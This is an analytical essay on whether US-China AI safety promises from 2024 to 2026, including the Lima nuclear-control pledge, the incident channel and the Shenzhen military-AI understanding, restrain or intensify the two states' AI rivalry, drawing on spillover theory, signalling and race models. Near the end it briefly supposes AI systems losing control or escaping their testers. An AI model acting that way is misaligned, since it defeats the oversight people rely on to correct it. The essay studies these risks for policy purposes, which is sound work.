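# Do AI safety commitments between rival states affect their military and commercial AI competition?

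## What the United States and China have promised each other, and what would count as spillover

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI) and compete over it militarily and commercially. Since 2024 their governments have also made each other promises about AI safety. A safety commitment is a state's promise, whether written down or only spoken by its leaders, to reduce the risk of AI accidents, misuse or loss of control. Officials and scholars disagree about whether such promises slow the competition, speed it up or have no effect.

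The most recent promise dates from 19 November 2026, when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen around the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions involving AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he added that this had nothing to do with competition. Competition continued around the meeting, however, and on 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to tighten its export controls, the legal limits on selling or renting out technology abroad, here mainly advanced AI chips. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a new chip rule took effect on the day the leaders met.

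When a promise and a restriction come in the same week, the promise could be empty, or the restriction might have been harsher without the promise. Telling which is true requires knowing exactly what the two states promised and what an effect of those promises would look like.

### The promises, 2024 to 2026

The first talks in the series produced no promises. Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to open government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes two delegations with rather different purposes. The American side, led by the White House National Security Council and the State Department, treated the meeting as a specialised channel for managing risk. The Chinese side seemed to see it more as one pillar of a steadier relationship,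 much as it had seen earlier climate talks, and a government with that aim gets much of what it wants simply by holding the talks.

Biden and Xi made the first substantive promise in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their own written summaries of the meeting. The newsletter post *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with leading to the statement. It covers only the decision to use a weapon, and leaves open how far AI may be used in the systems that detect an attack, advise a commander or transmit the order. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing whom the post cites, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, and wants the two countries to agree on red lines instead.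 The two governments did not take up that idea, and after Lima they held no formal discussion of AI risks until 2026.

Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 ended the freeze, at least formally. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, announced on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. He gave no agenda. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers Boeing aircraft, soybeans, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. Yet Bessent ranked the AI talks among the trip's three most important achievements. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), he also said the talks were meant to produce a "protocol" of best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, a purpose Guo had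 not mentioned.

Chinese officials and academics described a wider and more guarded agenda. The ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke of a "race to the top" on safety. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wanted the two sides to exchange methods for testing models and reports of accidents, but warned that China would not let the United States bring it into review frameworks that Americans alone had defined. Bessent had said that talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they had not started nine weeks after the announcement. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the first session was set for September.

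Xi's state visit to Washington in late September 2026 produced the only AI promises of the Trump period that both governments have published. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries "established" a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's text, given in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, matches this almost phrase for phrase, though it puts the next exchange in November rather than by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up related but separate work on military crisis communications.

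The only real difference between the American and Chinese accounts is what they call AI. The White House wrote "super intelligence", or SI, throughout and announced that the two leaders had agreed to use that term. Trump prefers it for AI of every kind, whereas researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, which are not the subject of the fact sheet. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) kept to "artificial intelligence". Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'* reported a Chinese spokesperson's reply to reporters that China respects the phrase the American side uses. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* observed that China had neither confirmed nor denied Trump's version. The difference is trivial in itself, but it allows an American report of what Xi accepted to be checked against a Chinese one, and the American report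 claimed more.

The incident channel has larger gaps than its vocabulary. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder consulted by the news agency AFP, asked whether a stolen model or an AI-driven market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the line. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche considered what would happen if AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure by accident. He saw no clear way for the US government to assure the Chinese government that this was not an attack. A working channel would provide a way to do that. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New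 AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent in early November described the channel's purpose as a direct line for prompt warning of serious incidents.

The Shenzhen promise sounds the most ambitious but has the least to support it. Bessent gave three versions of it in one interview. The broadest was that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Another was that AI must not be autonomous in "major military actions". The narrowest was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general who orders an offensive and then lets a swarm of drones pick its own targets would keep the narrowest version but break the broadest.

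No written text settles which version the leaders meant. In the official Chinese summary of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control, but the summary does not mention military decisions. Xi had already used the line about human control at the White House in September, according to *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓* by Li Yan (李豔), who directs the technology and cybersecurity institute at CICIR, a leading Chinese foreign policy think tank. As of 20 November, the US government had not published its own account, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. VOA reported the following week that the military understanding was not in any written statement from the talks.

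Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026) reproduces its four points, and none concerns AI. The closest point promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

This doesn't show that Bessent misreported the conversation, since a summary can leave out things the leaders agreed. But the only evidence for the promise is one official's word, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side has explained how it would work. It is also unclear what makes an operation "major".

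On 20 November, Trump also promised a future agreement, telling reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. At the same press conference, Trump said, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to CBS News, as cited in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

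There seems to be no public report that the dialogue due in November held a session of its own. The Korea Times had suggested in September that "the next exchange" might mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If it did, the exchange was part of an afternoon's talks on everything from Taiwan to fentanyl, and it produced Bessent's account and Trump's remark. Otherwise, November appears to have passed without an exchange. The word "next" is also puzzling, since it implies an earlier round. Bessent did discuss the incident channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the September summit, but Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* described the November talks as the inaugural ones. Bessent had expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, but no agreed text on that appears to have come out.

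The written record of the promises looks like this:

| Promise | American government text | Chinese government text |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Lima, November 2024) | Yes | Yes |
| A government dialogue on AI (Beijing, May 2026) | Not in the summit fact sheet; Bessent's remarks only | Yes |
| The dialogue again, and a channel for AI incidents (Washington, September 2026) | Yes | Yes |
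| Humans in major military decisions (Shenzhen, November 2026) | No; Bessent's interview only | No; a general line on human control |
| "Joint guardrails" (November 2026) | No; Trump's spoken remark only | Not in the summit summary |

None of these is a treaty, and none gives either side a right to inspect anything. Apart from Lima, the governments have committed in writing only to talk, and the only promises to hold back in some way are spoken ones made by Americans. A promise to talk can hardly restrain a weapons programme directly, so any effect on the competition has to be indirect.

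### What would count as spillover

Spillover is a change in competition outside a commitment's own terms that would not have happened without the commitment. If the American and Chinese armed forces keep a human in charge of every nuclear launch, as the two countries promised in Lima, that is compliance, not spillover. If the officers who worked on that promise get used to the idea and put human checks on conventional missiles too, that is restraining spillover, which makes the wider competition slower or safer. If each side instead moves the engineers it no longer needs for nuclear automation into autonomous submarines, that is intensifying spillover, which makes the wider competition faster or more dangerous.

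Both countries might also keep the promise fully while everything else continues as before. The commitment would then have no effect on the competition, but it could still serve its own purpose. A rule that prevents one accidental nuclear launch is worth having even if it never slows chip production.

These definitions are harder to apply when speed and danger move in opposite directions. If American and Chinese laboratories shared a good method of testing models, they might release new models faster but with less risk per release, and one would have to weigh both changes. The definitions also require a commitment's terms to be clear, because spillover is whatever lies outside them. Human checks on a drone swarm would count as compliance under Bessent's broadest version of the Shenzhen understanding, but as spillover under the narrowest.

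### Military and commercial competition

Military competition is over weapons, command systems and doctrine, the ideas and habits that guide how armed forces fight. It need not involve new hardware. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's People's Liberation Army wants AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. Commercial competition is over models, chips and markets. A promise may affect only one of these competitions. The Shenzhen understanding covers only armed forces, while Bessent's "protocol" of May would mainly affect the companies that build and release models.

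Chips and frontier models (the most capable models at any given time) belong to both competitions because they are dual use, meaning they have civilian and military uses. The processors that train a company's chatbot can also train a system that plans air strikes, and a model that is good at finding flaws in software can help a bank repair its network or help an intruder break into it. In the CNBC interview, Bessent treated the commercial race as a matter of defence, arguing that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best protection against dangerous Chinese models that attackers already use.

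The Board of Trade that the two governments set up in 2026 handles "non-sensitive goods". As the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out, that phrase excludes advanced semiconductors, AI and military technology. So a change in chip controls counts as a change in both the military and the commercial competition.

Dual use can also mean that the same thing can serve both safety and capability, and this sense causes more trouble for safety talks. To find out whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon, testers have to measure how capable it is in biology. A regulator can use the results to see what to worry about, but the developer, or a rival who gets hold of them, can also use them to see how good the model is and where to improve it.

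### How to tell whether a commitment changed anything

Testing for spillover means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the commitment. Nobody can observe the latter, so it has to be inferred, and simply comparing the competition before and after a summit can easily give the wrong answer.

The timing of the US chip curbs of 16 November does not show whether safety talks affected them. The curbs came seven weeks after the September agreement on an incident channel, but a scandal at Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, probably prompted them. It had just brought down the company's chief executive and drawn attention to the ways Chinese firms got around the existing controls. A critic might still conclude from the timing that the talks had failed to restrain the government, or even that they had given it cover to get tougher. Without the talks, though, the curbs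 might well have come anyway, and they might have been harsher.

The competition can also affect whether the two countries make commitments. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve AI talks with China. If Chan is right, a calm period after a summit may reflect the same confidence that made the summit possible. Warmer relations could also lead to both a promise and a pause in hostilities without one causing the other. And a commitment may do some good even if the competition speeds up, since it might have sped up more without the commitment.

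Better evidence would be an official's record of holding back a measure for the sake of the talks, or a comparison with a similar technology on which the two states had promised nothing. It also helps to show how a commitment had its effect. Someone who claims that a hotline slowed an arms programme, for example, should be able to say whose decision it changed. A claim of no effect needs the same kinds of evidence. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University says that the Shenzhen summit will not alter the American choice to compete with China. He may well be right, but this is also a judgement about what would happen without the summit.

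There are four main positions on whether safety commitments affect the wider competition. Some hold that they restrain it, because working together on a shared danger builds communication channels, knowledge and trust that the two sides then use elsewhere. Others hold that commitments leave the competition unchanged, because governments promise only what requires little sacrifice and keep chips and weapons out of safety talks. A third group expects commitments to intensify the competition, as states shift their efforts to whatever an agreement doesn't restrict, or take more risks because each step seems safer. A fourth group holds that safety commitments restrain a rival only when a government bargains for that restraint by tying the commitment to something the other side wants, such as access to chips.

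## The case that safety commitments restrain the wider competition

People who expect safety commitments to calm the wider competition rarely expect them to end it. Xiao Qian, deputy director of an international security centre at Tsinghua University, made the Chinese case just before the September summit in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Xiao called it unrealistic to think that talks would eliminate strategic competition, but hoped they would stop it from turning into avoidable crises. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, were about as cautious in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). They wrote that talks might lead to shared norms over time, but would at best keep AI from causing crises and help leaders halt a slide into conflict.

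Both still expect a first promise to have effects beyond its terms. Xiao wants emergency contact points to grow into crisis channels, and Stokes and Remler want talks on nuclear weapons to extend to conventional ones. A promise could do this by changing what one state believes about the other's aims, or by easing its fear that the other will cause a disaster. It could also give officials and experts a stake in cooperation and start habits that later extend to other issues.

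### Reassurance about a rival's aims

A state that thinks its rival wants to dominate it has a reason to race even if it would rather not. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) argue that if Chinese leaders come to see American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, they may cut corners on safety or even speed up plans to invade Taiwan. If the United States convinces them that it does not aim to threaten that rule, they get "more breathing room" to take precautions.

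An aggressive state also wants to look harmless, a problem that Andrew Kydd, an American political scientist, analyzed in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Kydd defines trusting a rival as believing that it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. He argues that states build this trust through costly signals, which are acts that a state with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating.

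Suppose, hypothetically, that a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival wants restraint and a 60% chance that it is aggressive. Out of 100 such rivals, 40 would be restrained and 60 aggressive. If 95% of restrained states and 90% of aggressive ones would make a certain statement, 38 restrained rivals and 54 aggressive ones would make it. A government that hears the statement should therefore raise its estimate of the chance of restraint only from 40% to 38 out of 92, or about 41%. If 80% of restrained states and 20% of aggressive ones would carry out a certain act, 32 restrained rivals and 12 aggressive ones would do it. A government that sees the act should raise its estimate from 40% to 32 out of 44, or about 73%.

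| What the rival does | Restrained states that would do it | Aggressive states that would do it | Chance of restraint if it does | Chance of restraint if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the statement | 95% | 90% | 41% | 25% |
| Carries out the costly act | 80% | 20% | 73% | 14% |

On these numbers, it would take about 26 statements to reassure as much as the one act, even if each were independent evidence, which it wouldn't be. The last column shows why leaders make such statements anyway. A government gains one percentage point of trust by making a statement but loses fifteen by refusing, so an aggressive government has a strong reason to make one.

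The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions looks like a statement of this kind. A government that planned to automate most of its forces could still say that humans should take part in major decisions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent, in the same interview where he described the understanding, said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Chinese officials probably learned more about American aims from the chip restrictions than from the understanding.

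A nonbinding statement about AI's dangers might matter inside each country even if the other side doesn't believe it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told Associated Press in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) that Trump and Xi did not need a formal agreement and could "create political space" by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. An official who proposes a joint testing standard runs less risk once the president has said that the danger is real.

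An inspection would reassure a rival more than a statement would, provided that it hurts an aggressive state more than a restrained one. Any government that opens a data centre to foreign inspectors gives up some secrecy, but only one that is cheating also risks exposure. If the host could choose which buildings the inspectors saw, a much larger share of aggressive states would agree to inspection. If 70% of them accepted instead of 20%, the chance that an inspected state was restrained would be about 43%, hardly higher than after a statement.

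Neither side may want to make the first concession. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way round this, called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction. One state announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule whatever the rival says, and invites the rival to respond in kind. It keeps the means to defend itself throughout and takes larger steps only if the rival reciprocates. Brundage and Werner suggest that the US government could pay to fix security flaws in widely used open-source software, which would also benefit Chinese users. They don't link this idea to Osgood, but it would suit his method. It might even work as a costly signal, since a government planning to attack through those flaws would be giving up some of its own weapons.

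### Less fear of a reckless rival

A government may also race because it thinks its rival is careless. It may reason that if someone is going to build a dangerous system, the more careful side should build it. Senator Ted Cruz made a crude version of this argument in September, when he said that if there had to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. A commitment that improved testing in Chinese laboratories would weaken this argument for speed, and better American testing would weaken it for people in Beijing who worry about American accidents.

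The United States has acted on similar reasoning before. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes American cooperation with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This cooperation made Soviet weapons safer, which made Americans safer too. RAND warns that help with Chinese AI safety must not also advance Chinese capabilities.

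Chinese commentators stress that AI accidents can harm countries whether they are ahead or behind. Chen (2026) argues in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that shared risks would remain even if one country won the AI race. That is right about some risks, such as an AI system that escapes everyone's control. But a government can accept this argument and still want to win, because winning also brings wealth and military power.

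Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News in *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that American leaders regard AI as risky, but that technological competition is their first concern when they think about China. If she is right, being less worried about Chinese accidents would remove only a secondary reason for American speed, which limits how much a safer rival would slow the race. A more careful China might even worry some Americans more, if care made its products better.

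### Officials, experts and habits that spread

The theory that cooperation on one subject leads to cooperation on others comes from the study of European integration. Ernst Haas's *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) examined the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four neighbours under common rules less than a decade after the Second World War. Haas called the way such cooperation expanded "spillover".

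The process was partly technical. As Niemann and Schmitter explain in *Neofunctionalism* (2009), a common market in coal and steel works badly unless governments also coordinate the transport that carries the coal, so solving one problem creates pressure to solve the next. The process was also political, because companies, unions and parties that gained from the common market began to turn to the new institutions and press for more integration. Leon Lindberg, who developed the theory alongside Haas, added that European working groups brought thousands of national officials into frequent contact, which made them more likely to look for joint solutions. The staff of the Community's executive, the High Authority, also wanted its powers to grow and helped governments trade concessions.

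A similar technical pressure could arise from the AI incident channel. Before officials can use it, they have to agree on what counts as an incident, how to rate its severity, and which tests to use for the rating. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has pointed to the same need in military AI, where each country could claim to keep "meaningful human control" but mean something very different by it. According to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*, Jiang and Melanie Sisson of Brookings took part in a dialogue of American and Chinese experts that built on the Lima promise about nuclear weapons. Sisson proposed that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on another country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure, and Jiang proposed similar limits. Neither government has adopted such a rule, but if both did, it would be a clear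 case of restraining spillover.

Some officials expect the agenda to grow. In November, The Straits Times quoted Bessent as saying that as AI advances, "so will the need to engage in new areas of risk management". RAND concludes from the nuclear locks that past contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. Xiao proposes a joint technical working group that meets regularly, and safe venues, perhaps in third countries, where researchers can disagree openly without risking their careers or future visas. But Xiao also reports that American and Chinese researchers now have fewer chances to meet. And much of the knowledge about frontier AI is in companies and universities, while governments have the authority to act on it, so researchers who come to trust each other may have little influence on a decision about missiles.

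The obvious objection is that Haas's mechanism relied on common institutions, which rivals lack. The High Authority had its own powers and a staff with an interest in extending them, while the US-China incident channel has neither. Niemann and Schmitter add that the theory presumes democratic governments and fairly developed, diversified economies. The United States and China are also building competing institutions. Xiao notes that some in Washington see China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as an answer to the American-led grouping Pax Silica. Lindberg's point about contact between national officials could carry over from Europe, since that contact does not need a High Authority. But he was describing thousands of officials who met all the time, and American and Chinese officials have held only a handful of talks on AI.

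Haas himself came to doubt the theory. In 1958 he thought spillover was more or less automatic, and he predicted a European political community within the twelve-year transitional period set by the Treaty of Rome. In 1965–66 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, paralysed the European institutions by withdrawing from their meetings. By the mid-1970s Haas had declared the theory obsolete. He softened this in 2004, writing that it was "no longer obsolescent", but by then other scholars had revised it heavily.

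The revised theory gives much less reason to expect spillover. Niemann and Schmitter hold that technical pressure leads to further cooperation only when the people in charge find it compelling, which is most likely when the original goal matters a great deal to them and depends heavily on the next area. Schmitter also allows for "spill-back", in which states withdraw from what they had already agreed. By this reasoning, the incident channel could plausibly lead to shared definitions and perhaps shared tests, because it would hardly work without them. It does not depend on changes to chip controls or drone programmes in the way a coal market depends on railways, so any functional spillover will probably stay close to safety.

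### Whether rivals return each other's restraint

Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985) that rivals without common institutions can still cooperate if each expects the other to respond in kind. They argued that this works best when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, have reliable information about each other's conduct and find out quickly when it changes. A regular AI dialogue could help provide that information. It can do less to make leaders expect a long relationship if they believe, as Trump says he does, that whoever wins at AI simply wins, because a state that expects a final victory has little reason to fear what its rival will do afterwards.

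Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race with such a prize. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more each round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each, while an Unsafe player facing a Safe one earned 2.4 and left the other with 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player who had gone furthest won 100 units but risked losing everything. That risk grew with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

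The main analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. The results did not support either of the researchers' predictions, which were that people would be more cautious at 90% than at 60% and that their general taste for risk would affect their choices.

The researchers then explored the data and found that players tended to follow their opponents. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. The link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057) in the type of analysis they had preregistered, which allows for differences between pairs. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often, at least after a round in which both had played Safe. This second finding, which gives the paper its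 title, is even less certain, as it was significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113).

The copying somewhat supports the case for restraint, because it suggests that if a commitment gets one side to act more safely, the other may follow, though recklessness spreads in the same way. The players made no promises and could not talk to each other, so the experiment can't show whether a promise would get them to start acting safely. Only the winner ran a risk in the experiment, whereas a serious AI accident could harm both countries.

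### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that two selfish states could both prefer a moratorium on superintelligence, because losing control of it would harm both. In its model, each state chooses once, either to race or to pause. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its system, which does harm C to both countries. A state that pauses takes full precautions and avoids the risk of losing control of its own system, but it is less likely to win against a rival that races. If both pause, one still wins, so the "moratorium" is a delay for the sake of safety.

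The model sets the value of a safe win at 1. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 if the loser does just as well to 1 if the winner takes everything. Uncertainty about the technology is σ (sigma), and a higher σ makes the outcome depend less on who is ahead. If q is the chance that the rival would win when both make the same choice, a state whose rival pauses will want to pause too when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

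When two equal rivals compete in a winner-takes-all race with σ at 0.1, both race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. The paper calls this outcome Preemption. Above about 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced (Safe Harmony). Between those thresholds, both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each will pause only if it expects the other to (Trust). Reducing W to 0.7 or raising σ to 0.2 lowers the 1.6 threshold to about 0.8.

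Reassurance matters in the Trust range. Suppose that a restrained rival pauses and an aggressive one races. If losing control is three times as bad as winning is good, a state does better to pause if the chance that its rival is restrained exceeds about 48%. In the earlier example, the leaders' statement raised that chance from 40% to 41%, which would not be enough, but the costly act raised it to 73%, which would. If losing control is only twice as bad, the threshold rises to 79%, and even the costly act would not be enough. If it is five times as bad, the threshold falls to 20%, and the state would need no signal at all. Both states must be this confident, because even a restrained rival will pause only if it believes the other is likely enough to be restrained.

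A race is harder to stop when one state is ahead. If one state has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, its rival won't join a pause until the cost reaches about 3.6. For costs between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader would pause even though its rival keeps racing, which the paper calls Subversion. Players who were behind in the experiment also seemed less inclined to play safe, though the evidence for this was weak. If the United States is ahead, China would therefore be harder to persuade to pause.

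The model has the states choose only once, and it ignores how either could check that the other had paused or trust it to stay paused. Its main condition also concerns what leaders believe about the danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control of AI is rising, and cite open letters from researchers, American opinion polls and the new government safety institutes. This is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, says that they do not see AI as an existential threat and worry more about a mass movement that could use it to topple the Communist Party. Xi did warn of a "loss of control" in June 2026, according to CBS News, but his government has rejected calls to slow development, which it regards as an American attempt to stay ahead.

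A safety dialogue might therefore restrain the race more by changing leaders' view of the technology than by changing their view of each other. If American and Chinese experts compared cases of models escaping their testers' control, and this made their leaders more afraid, C would rise for both governments and each would need less trust in the other to agree to a pause.

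## The case that safety commitments leave competition untouched

A government that comes to fear AI can still promise only what it already planned to do. Some people who follow the US-China talks expect this and conclude that safety commitments won't change the wider competition. They often also advise governments to practise insulation, which means deliberately keeping safety talks separate from disputes over trade, chips and arms.

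The prediction is that a safety commitment will not affect the race for chips and weapons. Advocates of insulation want to keep disputes over chips and weapons from ending the commitment. Someone can accept either view without the other. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wants insulated talks partly because he hopes they will ease the race. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, also wants narrow talks but expects them to change little by themselves.

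### Promises that ask for little

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996) gives the best theoretical reason to believe the prediction. It responds to scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties even when nobody punishes violations. Those scholars concluded that punishment matters little, and that most breaches come from vague wording or a lack of means and can be fixed with better information and technical help.

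Downs and colleagues replied that states choose which treaties to sign, so a high rate of compliance may mean only that they avoid treaties they would find hard to keep. They imagine a school board member whose district's orchestras have lost three-quarters of their rehearsals but make no more mistakes at concerts than those in the next district. She decides that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

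The article calls a treaty deep if keeping it means acting very differently from how a state would act with no treaty at all. In its example, two countries each charge a 100% tariff on the other's goods. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other keeps its word. As the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal. In the model, a threat to suspend the deal for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even a threat to end it permanently cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

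Some of the American-Soviet arms agreements of the 1970s fit this argument well. The first froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. The next, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%.

Downs and colleagues accept that some later agreements were deeper, including the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe and the START treaty, which cut strategic warheads by about 40%. They partly discount these because the Soviet political system that would otherwise have kept the weapons no longer exists. This reasoning is more convincing for START, which the two sides signed months before the Soviet Union dissolved, than for the 1987 missile treaty. It also makes their argument hard to refute, because its defenders can answer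 any example of a demanding agreement that survived without enforcement by saying that the states would have changed course anyway.

The selection argument is only about the behavior an agreement covers, so it doesn't rule out spillover, which is change in other behavior. It does make spillover less likely. An easy agreement frees no engineers for other projects, because nobody has to stop work, and signing it isn't credible evidence of a state's intentions, because the state gives nothing up. But the officials who negotiate it still meet and learn about each other, which could cause spillover.

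### How much Lima and Shenzhen asked

The 2024 Lima promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons seems to have been easy to make. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander argue in their Brookings article that the two governments negotiated the timing and context of the announcement, but not adherence to the policy. Each had its own reasons for keeping humans in control, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. If that is right, the promise required almost no change in behavior, and continued human control over nuclear weapons would not be evidence that it worked. MacCarthy and Schonander don't see this as a defect, and suggest that later understandings could follow the same pattern.

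In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire calls the Lima promise sensible but doubts that many more like it will follow. He thinks nuclear weapons are "likely a class of one" and sees no other military capability for which both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 seems to contradict him, since it covers conventional forces too. But the narrowest of Bessent's three versions requires only that a human take part in launching a major operation, which any general staff would presumably plan for anyway. The broadest version, which requires a human in every military decision that involves AI, would be a deep commitment, but there is no sign yet that either country's armed forces have changed their plans to meet it.

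Trump's stated reasons for promising little suggest that competition limits safety commitments more than they limit it. At the September summit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he has also said he opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology.

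But an easy promise can become harder to keep. Perhaps neither government wants to automate nuclear launch today, but faster missiles could leave their leaders less time to decide, and a general might then argue for letting software make more of the decision. In that situation, both countries would have to give up more to keep the Lima promise than they did in 2024, and only then would anyone learn whether it restrains them.

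### AI safety in parallel

Sheehan (2026) makes the fullest case that safety commitments leave competition untouched, in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Under his approach, "AI safety in parallel", each country would reduce the risks of its own AI because it believes its national security requires this, whatever the other does. The most important decisions would therefore be domestic. Talks would help the two countries exchange warnings and testing methods, and learn what precautions the other takes. Binding agreements would be helpful but not necessary.

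Sheehan rejects bargaining over chips because AI safety is a difficult and changing technical problem, and he thinks a government that works on it only as a concession to a rival will do so half-heartedly. If Chinese officials want only access to chips, he says, the United States should walk away.

There is some evidence that China would do safety work for its own reasons. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, points out that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, said that their results resembled his company's. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Chinese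 companies seem to be less far along than Chinese researchers, since only five of ten leading developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year.

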